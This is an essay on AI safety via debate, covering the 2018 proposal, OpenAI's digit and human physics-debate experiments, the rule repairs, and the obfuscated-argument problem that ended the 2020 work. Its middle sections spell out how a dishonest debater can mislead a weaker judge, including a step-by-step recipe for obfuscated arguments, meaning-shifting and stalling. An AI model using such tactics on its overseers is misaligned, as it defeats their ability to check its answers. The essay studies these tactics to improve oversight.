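# Was Setting Aside AI Safety via Debate in 2020 Premature?

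## How debate works and what stopped in 2020

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems that know more than the people who supervise them. Two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which one argued better. Training rewards each system for winning. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then researchers at OpenAI, published the idea in May 2018. Language models could not carry on an argument then, so a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the AI systems. In December 2020, two members of the team, Beth Barnes and Christiano, reported a problem they could not fix, and the experiments ended soon after. Language models later became good enough to debate, and other researchers took up the idea again, which raises the question of whether the OpenAI team stopped too early.

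### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgement. People rate what a system does, and training pushes the system towards whatever earned good ratings. This works as long as people can tell good from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how much the human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. A person could hardly steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but can see whether the robot has done one. Some questions are harder still, because a bad answer looks fine when its flaw is too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be unsound in a way the person misses. That criticism then needs to be criticised in turn, and continuing this process produces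 a debate.

Small examples of this problem already existed. *Writeup*, the account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's 2019 experiments, mentions an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip shown to the human evaluator. It also gives an example without AI, in which a physicist who is paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson has an incentive to be lazy and wrong. A machine with superhuman knowledge of physics would face the same incentive.

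Researchers now use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge without help. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (March 2019), Irving called this the "scalability aspect" of OpenAI's safety work and named a method earlier than debate, Christiano's iterated amplification.

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. "Where should I go on holiday?" becomes separate questions about climate, the price of flights and passports. A model learns to imitate the person on these small tasks. The person then tackles larger questions with the model's help, a second model learns to imitate the two working together, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, a single model replaces a huge tree of questions and sub-questions. The hope is that its answers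 stay trustworthy because a person was trying to answer well at every point of the original tree. Barnes explained in April 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, that debate uses much the same tree but follows one path down it. Trying out debate on people therefore takes only two debaters and a judge, while acting out a 30-part amplification tree takes 30 people, none of whom may see the whole.

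### The game, move by move

Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge might be instructed, for example, to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss.

The 2018 paper gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. A judge who saw only this answer could not tell whether a better place exists. Her opponent, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and he would win if the debate ended there. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and now Alaska looks right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater believes that no further statement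 could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debate does not end when the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening and sure of Alaska one move later.

The debaters don't list every consideration, and neither mentions Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer. A debater who switches answers loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have conceded that Bali is better than Alaska. A debater can also win by attacking one bad argument and letting several others pass, whereas speakers in competitive debating lose credit for leaving an opponent's points unanswered.

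The debates take place during training. The debaters can be two copies of one model, which learns by playing against itself, as the program AlphaZero did with Go. Because human time is limited, a second model trained to predict the judge's verdicts can decide most of the debates. After training, the user needs only the opening answer. If the method works, the system could have defended that answer against an equally capable opponent.

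Whether debate works depends on Irving and his co-authors' claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical matter, which may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope that training settles into a state where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, since neither could gain by doing anything else. The rules don't force either debater to lie, because each picks its own answer and can agree with its opponent if it thinks the opponent is right.

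### Why one line of argument might stand for the whole

The full argument for a correct answer includes every objection, every reply to each objection, and so on, which can form a tree too large for any judge to read. A debate shows the judge one path through this tree. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree because each debater, wanting to win, picked the strongest move available at every fork. If a better objection had existed, the opponent would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice can't judge a professional's opening move, which depends on all the games that could follow from it, but can count the score at the end of one game between two strong players. That score is some evidence about the quality of the moves that led to it.

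Barnes and colleagues illustrate their rules with an example about counting primes. A dishonest debater (one defending a wrong answer) claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Asked to back this up, the dishonest debater claims five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. There are actually four primes up to 10, so the honest debater, who defends the correct answer, challenges that count. Pressed again, the dishonest debater claims three primes up to 5, which is correct, and two from 6 to 10, where the only prime is 7. The judge now needs to check only the five numbers from 6 to 10. With a range of a million, about twenty halvings would narrow the dispute to a single number.

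The dishonest debater cannot escape because a false total must have a false part. The 2018 paper uses the same reasoning to prove a theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, so the honest one may not know which half to challenge. Irving (2019) raised this difficulty himself in an April talk, *Safety at OpenAI*. In his example, Alice claims that there are no black swans, because otherwise Bob would find one. Bob cannot find one but insists that they might exist. His failure is good evidence for Alice's claim only if he is a strong searcher, and in general no argument inside the debate settles whether he is. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported a problem of the same kind, the obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion with a flaw that neither debater can locate.

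### The digit experiment

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) used pictures instead of text for the game because, as Amodei and Irving wrote in the accompanying blog post, "today's natural language modeling is insufficient for this task".

The pictures come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters see the whole digit, and the judge sees none of it at first. The honest debater names the true digit and the dishonest debater names another. They then take turns revealing one pixel of the pen stroke to the judge, until they have shown six, or four in a harder version. They cannot fake a pixel, though the dishonest debater can pick misleading ones. The judge then decides which of the two named digits fits better. The debaters have more information than the judge, which stands in for the advantage of systems that reason better than the judge.

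The judge was a small image classifier. The researchers first trained it to recognise digits from a handful of randomly chosen stroke pixels, then froze it. They did not train the debaters. A search program with full access to the judge played both sides, trying 10,000 continuations before every move.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, lie fixed in advance | Debate, lie left open |
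|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The debate columns give the share of images on which the honest debater won. For each image, the program played out all nine possible lies, and the researchers counted the image as a win for the dishonest side if any of them succeeded. This corrects for an advantage debate would otherwise have, since the judge of a debate chooses between two digits while the judge alone chooses among ten.

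In the version shown in the last column, the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit at the start and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could change its lie during the game. This removed much of the honest debater's advantage. With four pixels and the honest debater moving first, honesty won only 51.0% of the time, barely better than the judge did with random pixels. Much of the benefit of debate in this experiment therefore came from making the dishonest debater commit to a digit in advance. The lies that succeeded clustered on a few digits, with a 5 passing for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was partly because their rules let debaters reveal only pixels that contained ink. It would be easier to prove that a digit is not an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 needs ink.

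The result is real but fairly thin evidence for debate. It shows that the honest side comes out ahead when both sides play close to their best, the evidence cannot be forged and the judge is a fixed program. It doesn't address whether training would produce such players, or what happens once statements can be false or ambiguous, as they can in any language.

The OpenAI researchers also tried debate in natural language, in an informal test with people. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge cannot see. The players can say anything to the judge, true or false, and each may reveal one genuine pixel per game. Suppose Alice truthfully says that one spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green above or below the spot, and Bob's story gets harder to keep up. The researchers found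 that the honest player tended to win. Inventing a detailed lie takes effort, so they usually slowed down the judge's questions to give the liar a chance. They left formal tests for later.

### From the experiments to the stop, 2019 to 2021

By March 2019, Irving saw two ways to move debate from pictures to language, as he told the Future of Life Institute. Language models could perhaps manage very short debates, with an answer and a single objection. Or people could play the debaters, to test whether the game works at all when everyone involved is human.

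Irving had a particular reason to want experiments with people. In the April 2019 talk he suggested that debate can keep much stronger systems honest if the judge's reasoning and moral sense are above some threshold, but that it gets nowhere or ends in disaster if they are below it. He thought that people are somewhere near that threshold. He called this mostly an educated guess, said it needed testing by theory and experiment, and mentioned that OpenAI was trying to hire social scientists for this work.

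OpenAI's Reflection team, one of four safety groups there, did the work. It tried to learn what people want by asking them questions. Irving says in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the team. In the second half of 2019, a part of the team called "Reflection-Humans" ran debates between people. Its main researchers were Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving. After trying several kinds of question, they settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. An honest debater defended the right answer, and a dishonest one defended a clearly worse answer. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide, and the researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time. They ran debates, looked for the trick that had let the dishonest debater evade the honest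 one, changed the rules to block it, and started again.

They also wrote that a positive result would be a set of rules that held up against the hardest questions and the most devious dishonest play, and that a negative one would ideally be a clear problem showing why debate cannot work, at least for some classes of question. Their write-up was out by 12 February 2020, when a newsletter covered it. In it they said they would next work on the problem of arguments too big for either debater to understand. The project was still looking for people on 19 August 2020, the date of a post titled *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*.

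The second report, *Debate update*, came out on 23 December 2020. In it, Barnes and Christiano list the repairs they had made to the rules and describe the obfuscated argument, a problem for which they had no repair. They did not announce the end of the project, but they wrote that their thinking had turned to another approach, finding grounds to trust what a model has generalised from its training data without verifying each case through debate. They thought this was "probably better investigated through ML experiments or theoretical research than through human experiments."

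By April 2021 the group had dispersed. Barnes, who was still at OpenAI, told AXRP that she was "not actually working on debate anymore" and that Christiano had left and was starting his own research organisation.

Irving's departure is harder to date, and it matters because, by Barnes's account, debate was his idea. He was at OpenAI in April 2019 and was one of the main researchers on that autumn's work. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano thanked him for feedback and conversations but did not list him as a researcher on the project, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that he had left it before its last phase. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), recorded by July of that year, he leads the scalable alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so he moved between late 2019 and mid-2022. According to 80,000 Hours, he has since been chief scientist of the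 UK's AI Security Institute and co-founded Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence.

"The 2020 stop" refers only to one team at one company ending its experiments with human debaters, which were meant to find out which rules favour honesty. The date is approximate, since the experiments ended sometime between the December report and Barnes's remark in April. Other research on debate continued. When the host of AXRP asked Irving in 2022 what had happened to debate, he answered, "I'm still doing that stuff." Sam Bowman's later plan for debates between AI systems, which he presented in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, grew out of the 2018 paper and later work by Barnes and others.

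It is also unclear how much of the stop was a decision. The December report gives substantive reasons for turning to other methods. But Christiano left within months and Irving probably earlier, and a project with two principal researchers may not survive losing one of them, whatever its merits. The dated record is consistent with both a considered judgement about debate and a small team breaking up at a natural stopping point, and most likely both played a part.

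### What would make the stop premature

Stopping was premature if, given what could be known at the time, continuing was worth more than the best other use of the same people's time.

The definition requires comparing further debates between people with the other work Barnes and Christiano could do, which they thought was more promising. Further debates would surely have taught researchers something, but that does little to show that the two stopped too early. Anyone who believes they did has to show that another year of physics puzzles would have been more valuable than the other work.

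The question is also specifically about 2020, so debate's eventual success or failure would not settle it. If debate between language models turns out to work very well, that would show the idea had merit, but it would leave open whether a handful of people could have brought that success any closer in 2021, or had reason to expect it. If debate fails for good, carrying on might still have been the right choice in 2020, since a reasonable decision can turn out badly.

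Later results are still relevant to judging the 2020 decision. The strengths and weaknesses of debate that experiments found in 2024 or 2026 mostly existed in 2020, and a small team might have found some of them then with modest resources. Whatever such a team could have found counts as knowable in 2020, even if no one knew it. The speed at which language models improved counts as knowable only to the extent that people in 2020 had grounds to predict it.

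## The case that stopping was right

The case for stopping is that the experiments had already served their purpose. The team had wanted either a set of rules under which honesty wins or a clear reason why no rules could ensure that. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they had found such a reason in the obfuscated argument.

### How the team ran the debates

The debaters knew a good deal of physics and had thought hard about the puzzle, while the judges knew little. In the original 2019 design, which Barnes and colleagues describe, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would then read the transcripts and pick a winner. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy with judges' accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which might defend the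 right or wrong answer.

The workers tended to rush, so the researchers tried clever, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. Even these judges didn't reliably find the right answer, which suggested that the problem lay in the rules. The researchers dropped the statistical comparison and adopted the 90% target, partly because they could measure it faster and so change the rules more often.

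Suitable questions were hard to find. An attentive judge had to get a question wrong fairly often, the debaters had to get it right reliably, and no single insight could settle it. The team gave up on a question about slinkies because videos showed what a slinky does but none of the debaters could explain why, and a debate needs reasons to argue over. Several other questions had a second defensible answer, which the researchers noticed only when they tried to build the dishonest case. They later added a "question-definer", a person who knew no more physics than the judge and could clarify a question's wording without seeing the debate.

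The team also learned to select judges. Workers from Positly, another recruitment service, judged badly, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team then wrote a short test and accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This gave them careful judges who knew little physics.

By August 2020 the project was preparing for a harder test. Barnes asked for volunteers who were good at physics and deception, and who believed that a dishonest strategy ought to win. They would face honest debaters whom OpenAI was hiring at $30 an hour, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months. Judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. The team planned to start with a few volunteers, fix any flaws in the setup, and then increase the pressure by adding people or offering prizes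 for dishonest wins.

### The faults that new rules repaired

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could evade questions. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly. The opponent didn't want to answer, so they pretended not to understand and asked a question of their own. A judge who doesn't know the subject can't tell which question deserves an answer. On AXRP, Barnes compared this to listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake.

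The repair was a fixed structure in which both debaters write at the same time, each supporting an answer with a few short claims (two to four in the 2019 rules). Each debater then objects to parts of the other's argument, and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round. This repeats until the last round, which the judge uses to decide the whole debate. By then, the disagreement should be narrow enough to check.

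This structure let a dishonest debater offer several true claims that together suggested a false answer. The honest debater had to pick one claim to challenge, but none of them was wrong. The team therefore added a standing question to every round about which overall answer was better, given everything the debaters had just said. The honest debater could pick that question and explain why the true claims didn't support the conclusion.

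The researchers also stopped asking judges whether claims were true. "The King of France is bald" is hard to call true or false because France has no king, and less obvious examples have the same problem. Under the revised rules, both debaters answer a question and the judge chooses the better answer.

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a bubble inside an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over the side of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with its air bubble, or just the ice. The ice alone does come to displace more water, but that doesn't imply the water level rises, because the total displacement has not increased. The dishonest debater switched meanings depending on the attack, using the ice alone to defend the claim about displacement and the whole object to defend the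 step from displacement to spilling. The honest debater had 250 characters to explain this to a judge who already found displacement confusing.

The solution was cross-examination, which Barnes told AXRP was the rule she was most pleased with. It came out of a conversation with a colleague, Chelsea Voss. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose whichever meaning helps its case. The honest debater can then identify which step to attack if the copy answers consistently, or show the judge the contradiction if it doesn't.

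Nobody can save a copy of a person, so cross-examination with human debaters needed substitutes. In one, a debater who got a surprising answer could return to the point where the ambiguous term first appeared and continue the debate from there. In another, a teammate who had read the debate only up to that point answered in the original debater's place. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several worked examples, but they did not report how much more often honest debaters won with it.

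Dishonest debaters could also stall by looping. If a coin toss decided which debater chose the next claim, the dishonest debater could ask the same question whenever the choice fell to them, and the debate might never reach anything a judge could check. Forcing endless draws would be almost as damaging as winning, since a game that always ends in a draw can't train anyone to be honest. So the team made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the argument went next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, because exposing the mistake regains the lost points. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to find.

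The last group of repairs dealt with uncertainty. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge picks whichever answer looks better once the truth is known, the overconfident debater wins 98 times in 100. The team replaced wins and losses with a scoring rule that gives the best average score to whoever states the most accurate probabilities. They also had both debaters judge each claim on the assumption that the earlier claims by the debater who made it were true. An honest debater who knew that A and B couldn't both be true, but not which was false, could then give A a 50% chance and give B no chance if A was true.

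### The fault that remained

The researchers had run into the remaining problem in 2019, when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle (pressure falls where a fluid flows faster) to argue that the pressure would differ between the pipes, so the water from one would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say which step was mistaken.

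A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler, but Barnes and colleagues didn't want to depend on that preference. They wanted the judge to rule on one small claim, because weighing two large arguments seemed unlikely to work in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had a general recipe for producing such arguments:

1. The debater starts with the answer they have to defend, which may be false.
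2. They look for a related sub-claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong.
3. They check that the sub-claim is substantial enough to support their answer if the judge assumes it, and that an honest debater might plausibly have said it.
4. They argue that the sub-claim is true and that their answer follows from it. They then defend each of these claims in the same way.

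The recipe defeats the honest debater because the sub-claim has a 50% chance of being true. The honest debater would attack the sub-claim if it were obviously false, or the step from it to the answer if it were obviously true, since the mistake would then have to be in that step. With even odds, they have no idea which to attack. The dishonest debater may also assume their own earlier claims, so each false claim that the honest debater fails to refute makes the next one easier to defend.

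An example from formal logic shows how hard the mistake can be to find. To argue for a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Together these would prove F. In formal logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false, so exactly one of the debater's two statements is false. But neither debater knows whether A is true, so neither can tell which one it is.

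The debater then splits both claims again. To defend A, they pick another even-odds statement, B, and assert B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, they do the same with a statement C. There are now four claims, and the table shows which one is false in each case.

| A | The other statement | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| True | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
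| False | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| False | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

Each round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one of them false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims at the ends of the branches. Checking one at random gives about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one, and a 95% chance requires checking about 973 different claims. At five minutes per check, the time judges were due to get in August 2020, checking one argument would take about 81 hours.

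In the prime-counting debate, which also worked by repeated halving, the honest debater knew at every stage which half contained the false count. Here the honest debater has to guess ten times in a row, and the chance of guessing right every time is one in 1,024. Rules for choosing the next claim can't help, because they rely on the debater's knowledge of where the mistake is.

Random checks can expose some bad arguments even when they are large. If a conclusion would stand unless at least 100 of its 1,024 supporting claims were false, about 30 random checks would probably expose a bad argument. Barnes and Christiano therefore thought that debate could still work for arguments small enough to search, or robust enough to fail only when they contain many mistakes. Obfuscated arguments are too large to search, and a few mistakes are enough to make them fail.

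The construction in logic is artificial, but the researchers reported that they could build something similar for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early forks they couldn't tell which half of the tree held the flaw, and they saw no easy way to find it except by reading every claim. Irving and others had pointed out years before that the best play in a debate might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano thought the new finding was that people arguing in ordinary language could often create this situation on purpose.

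### Why an honest argument looks the same

Honest arguments can be just as long as this one, so judges cannot simply distrust any argument of this length. One honest argument that the researchers began to write out had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree finished. Among the endpoints they had reached, the widest gap between the two debaters' probabilities was roughly 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too demanding. In another honest argument, about icebergs, more than 20 claims had led to only one that a judge could settle. The researchers expected the honest debater to lose at one of the others unless they went back and rebuilt that part of the argument.

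A dishonest debater who faces such an argument can make the same complaint as an honest one, that there must be a mistake somewhere but they can't tell where. Either way, the judge sees a complicated argument, and one debater says a flaw is very unlikely while the other says it is likely enough to matter. Every claim the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost every claim will be correct if it is obfuscated.

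Barnes and Christiano looked for another sign of dishonesty. An obfuscated argument isn't how its author came to believe the conclusion, but this can also be true of an honest argument. An expert may reach a conclusion by intuition and then have to construct a longer argument for the judge. Obfuscated arguments also depend on many steps all being correct, but so do many sound arguments.

A reader commenting on the December report suggested that the two debaters could instead argue about whether the argument is suspicious. Someone who was apparently one of the researchers replied that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would work, because an expert's suspicion often rests on having solved many similar problems. "Doing it this way feels messy" may be a good reason, but it's hard to defend to someone who has never solved one. The judge is always in the position Barnes would be in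 with quantum physics. She said on AXRP that she would have no idea what a reasonable argument there looks like, whereas an argument about mechanics might strike her as fishy if it avoided the usual appeal to energy.

The researchers' simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can show that a number is composite without finding its factors, and supplies a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be wrong, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could use that ability to find the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater also insists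 that the proof of the primality test contains an error, though they can't say where either.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments are so different. The honest debater could probably convince a judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. If nobody can find a mistake, that is good evidence that the proof is sound. Failing to find the factors doesn't support the dishonest debater in the same way, because factoring is so hard that people would expect to fail even if the factors exist. Judges could also learn to reject any argument that rests on a problem as hard as factoring. The physics arguments didn't rest on a recognizably hard problem like this, so judges couldn't reject them that way. Experts can also miss errors in long arguments, as mathematicians did when they believed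 faulty proofs for years.

### What the complexity results say

This can also be described using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory they take to solve. A computation runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Theorists roughly equate this with being feasible. Exponential growth, where each additional symbol in the question might double the work, soon makes a computation infeasible.

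Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, H, which reads a question q and answers yes or no. On its own, H can handle the class of problems known as P. If a debater called Alice can give H a solution x to check, H can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find. Now let Bob respond with an objection y. The answer to q is yes if Alice has some x that survives every possible y:

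∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is a move" (∃) or "for every move" (∀) to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Perfect play in Go, with a limit on the number of turns, is one example. A judge with modest powers could therefore supervise answers that would take exponential time to compute. Irving and colleagues warned that these were only analogies and that they didn't expect real machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

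Cross-examination raised the limit to NEXP, the problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check, for the same reason it helped against ambiguity. Without it, a dishonest debater arguing about a computation whose intermediate states are too big to fit in the transcript can describe the halfway state so vaguely that some readings fit the first half and others fit the second, even though none fits both. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask an early copy of the opponent about any single digit of any state. The copy doesn't know why the digit matters, so the dishonest debater has in effect committed to a record of the entire computation, although nobody writes it down.

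Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which Barnes and Christiano never expected of real systems. They had hoped that a well-trained model would understand a subject well enough to find the part that mattered in an argument far too large to write out, and show it to the judge. The obfuscated argument was evidence against this, because a debater could be quite sure that a conclusion was false and still be unable to find the flaw in the argument for it.

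They concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class, MA (Merlin-Arthur). Merlin is powerful but untrusted, and he gives Arthur a proof of polynomial length. Arthur has limited time but can toss coins to decide what to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses a definition in which a true claim has some proof that Arthur accepts more than two-thirds of the time, and he accepts any proof of a false claim less than one-third of the time.

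In practice, a judge can therefore rely on debate only when a debater could have written out the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if there is enough computing power to check that many steps, an elaborate game is unnecessary, because both debaters can write out their complete arguments and a model trained to imitate a human checker can look for flaws in every line.

The theory behind this was unfinished. Barnes told AXRP that the result was fairly straightforward when every step of an argument has to be correct and the debaters have no idea where the flaw is, because the opponent can then do no better than pick branches at random. It was less clear for arguments that contain alternatives, where one part can fail and the conclusion can still hold. She said they still weren't sure they had got all of it right.

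### From the limit to the stop

Barnes and Christiano distinguished knowledge reached by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge learned from many examples. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning, and they argued that much of what an expert knows can't be put in that form. A physicist may be right to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write down, in any reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson who checked each step. The physicist's own argument is short because it uses concepts the physicist has learned to trust through experience.

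Barnes gave an example on AXRP of what this means for a model. A model might prefer to solve a problem using energy rather than forces because this has worked better in training. To defend the preference in a debate, it would have to claim that the method did well on the first half of its training data and well on the second half, and invite its opponent to dispute one of those claims. But a model keeps the preference without keeping a record of how each method did on each example.

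This gap was serious because the researchers wanted to be able to learn anything a model knows. They saw two ways forward. One was to look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws. The other, which they had already turned to, was to find reasons to trust what a model has learned from its data. They thought this approach needed machine learning experiments or theory more than debates between people. Imitative generalisation was one early proposal of this kind.

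The change of course makes more sense given what the researchers wanted from the experiments. Barnes said on AXRP that in one way the detailed rules were "basically totally irrelevant". They changed the rules to find out which problems were superficial and which were deep. She thought developers would probably end up using something closer to iterated amplification, and that Christiano mostly agreed. But debate was easier to try out on people, and a winning dishonest strategy in debate would point to a corresponding problem in amplification. The obfuscated argument does have a counterpart in amplification, where a set of sub-questions can look sensible but include some that the model can't answer. If the purpose was to find deep problems, better rules for physics debates were of little use once the researchers had found one.

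Further human debates would also have been hard to interpret. If volunteers had failed to produce convincing obfuscated arguments, the reason might only have been that people don't naturally argue that way. Barnes pointed out that debaters with enough training might become very good at it. A reassuring result from people would therefore have provided little evidence about AI systems, although a worrying one would have provided some, particularly as she admitted that her team had only "eyeballed" the arguments it already had.

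These are good reasons to stop improving the rules, but they don't show that debate was no longer worth studying. A method that can't verify everything a model knows may still verify a lot that people can't check for themselves. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors call the problems in MA "arguably the most important for safety", because they include the case where a model proposes a plan and gives a long argument that it will work. Losing PSPACE and NEXP rules out debates about exponentially large arguments, but few plans that people might want to check would need one.

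A model that reads every line may not make debate redundant either. It has to predict human judgement accurately on each line, and it can make almost no mistakes when a single flaw is fatal to the argument. If people do the checking themselves, the work is enormous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the best-known theorems about checking long proofs with little work fail when correctness depends on human judgement, which a checker can consult but can't analyse. They argue that competition between two debaters can still reduce the amount of human judgement required. Later theoretical work has extended some of debate's guarantees to debaters with limited computing power, as *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) mentions in passing.

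The discussion under the December report contains a similar concession. A reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance and then quote from each other's during the debate. The reply was that this would work but go no further than MA, and that it was close to how the writer expected people to run debates in practice. So even in the project's own view, the limit did not rule out a practical use for debate.

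Barnes and Christiano also named an option they did not pursue, which was to search for a class of arguments in which flaws are easy to find. Trained human debaters could have done part of this search without AI, by testing whether experts find mistakes more reliably in some subjects than in others, or in arguments of a certain shape. The obfuscated argument does not make such work pointless. The reason against it is that Barnes and Christiano judged their own time better used elsewhere, but they gave that judgement one sentence in the December report and did not compare the two programmes in detail.

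Not everyone thought the problem was fundamental. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote a widely read alignment newsletter, covered the report in January 2021. In *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, he agreed that it looked like a challenging problem and also affected iterated amplification, but he wasn't sure it would matter in practice. He felt it should be possible to deal with it using "whatever techniques we use for robustness", meaning methods for keeping a model reliable on strange or hostile inputs. He added that he was very confused about how the two fitted together and wanted to see more work.

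Shah didn't name a technique, and it is hard to think of one. The usual way to make a model robust is to find inputs that fool it and train it on the right answers. With an obfuscated argument, neither debater can say which step is wrong, so researchers can't train the judge to reject that step. They could use questions whose answers they already know, such as the physics puzzles, penalise judges for accepting the wrong conclusion, and hope that the judges become warier of obfuscated arguments in general. Testing whether trained models would generalise in this way would have taken machine learning experiments, so Shah's more hopeful view also gave Barnes and Christiano little reason to go on running debates between people.

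## The case that it was premature, and the case that debate was only waiting

Nobody seems to have argued in print that the OpenAI team stopped too early, so the case has to be pieced together from two sources. One is Barnes's account of how limited her evidence was, and the other is a defence of debate that Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, published three weeks after the December report. Irving thought debate wasn't finished because, in his view, nobody had yet tested it fully, and in 2022 he was still preparing to try it with language models.

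### What the team had not checked

The team wrote the obfuscated arguments and then judged for themselves how hard the flaws were to find. Barnes told AXRP in April 2021 that they "haven't robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can make such arguments in general. She felt pessimistic about debate, but didn't think the team's evidence should necessarily convince other people. She said the work was enough to convince the team to move on but was "really not very solid", and even "experiments" seemed to her a slightly strong word for it.

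In one of the published arguments, about a ball attached to a pole, the honest debater spread their doubt evenly over the steps, as anyone would who knew only that the conclusion was false. A reader of the December report had already asked whether the team had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaw. The reply, apparently from Barnes, was "Not systematically," and she added that she would be excited to see people do these experiments.

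A debater might doubt every part of an argument equally for two reasons. The flaw may be impossible to find for anyone with the debater's knowledge of physics, as the team believed, or the debater may not have understood the problem well enough. If a second expert with similar training had found the flaw in twenty minutes, that would have supported the second explanation conclusively for that argument.

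On AXRP, Barnes hoped that someone would test whether debaters can construct obfuscated arguments and whether people can tell them from honest ones. Neither test needs a language model. At the pay and hours OpenAI was offering in August 2020, a debater would have cost only about $1,300 over two months. For the second test, researchers could have asked people to sort a mix of 20 honest and 20 obfuscated arguments. Someone guessing would get 27 or more right about 2% of the time, so a score that high would have been decent evidence against the team's claim. Writing such long arguments would have been the expensive part.

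By Barnes's own reasoning, however, a failure to fool people would have proved little. The test could therefore mainly have confirmed what she and Christiano already believed, which would not have changed their course. It would have helped other researchers, who had only the team's impression to go on when deciding whether debate was worth their time.

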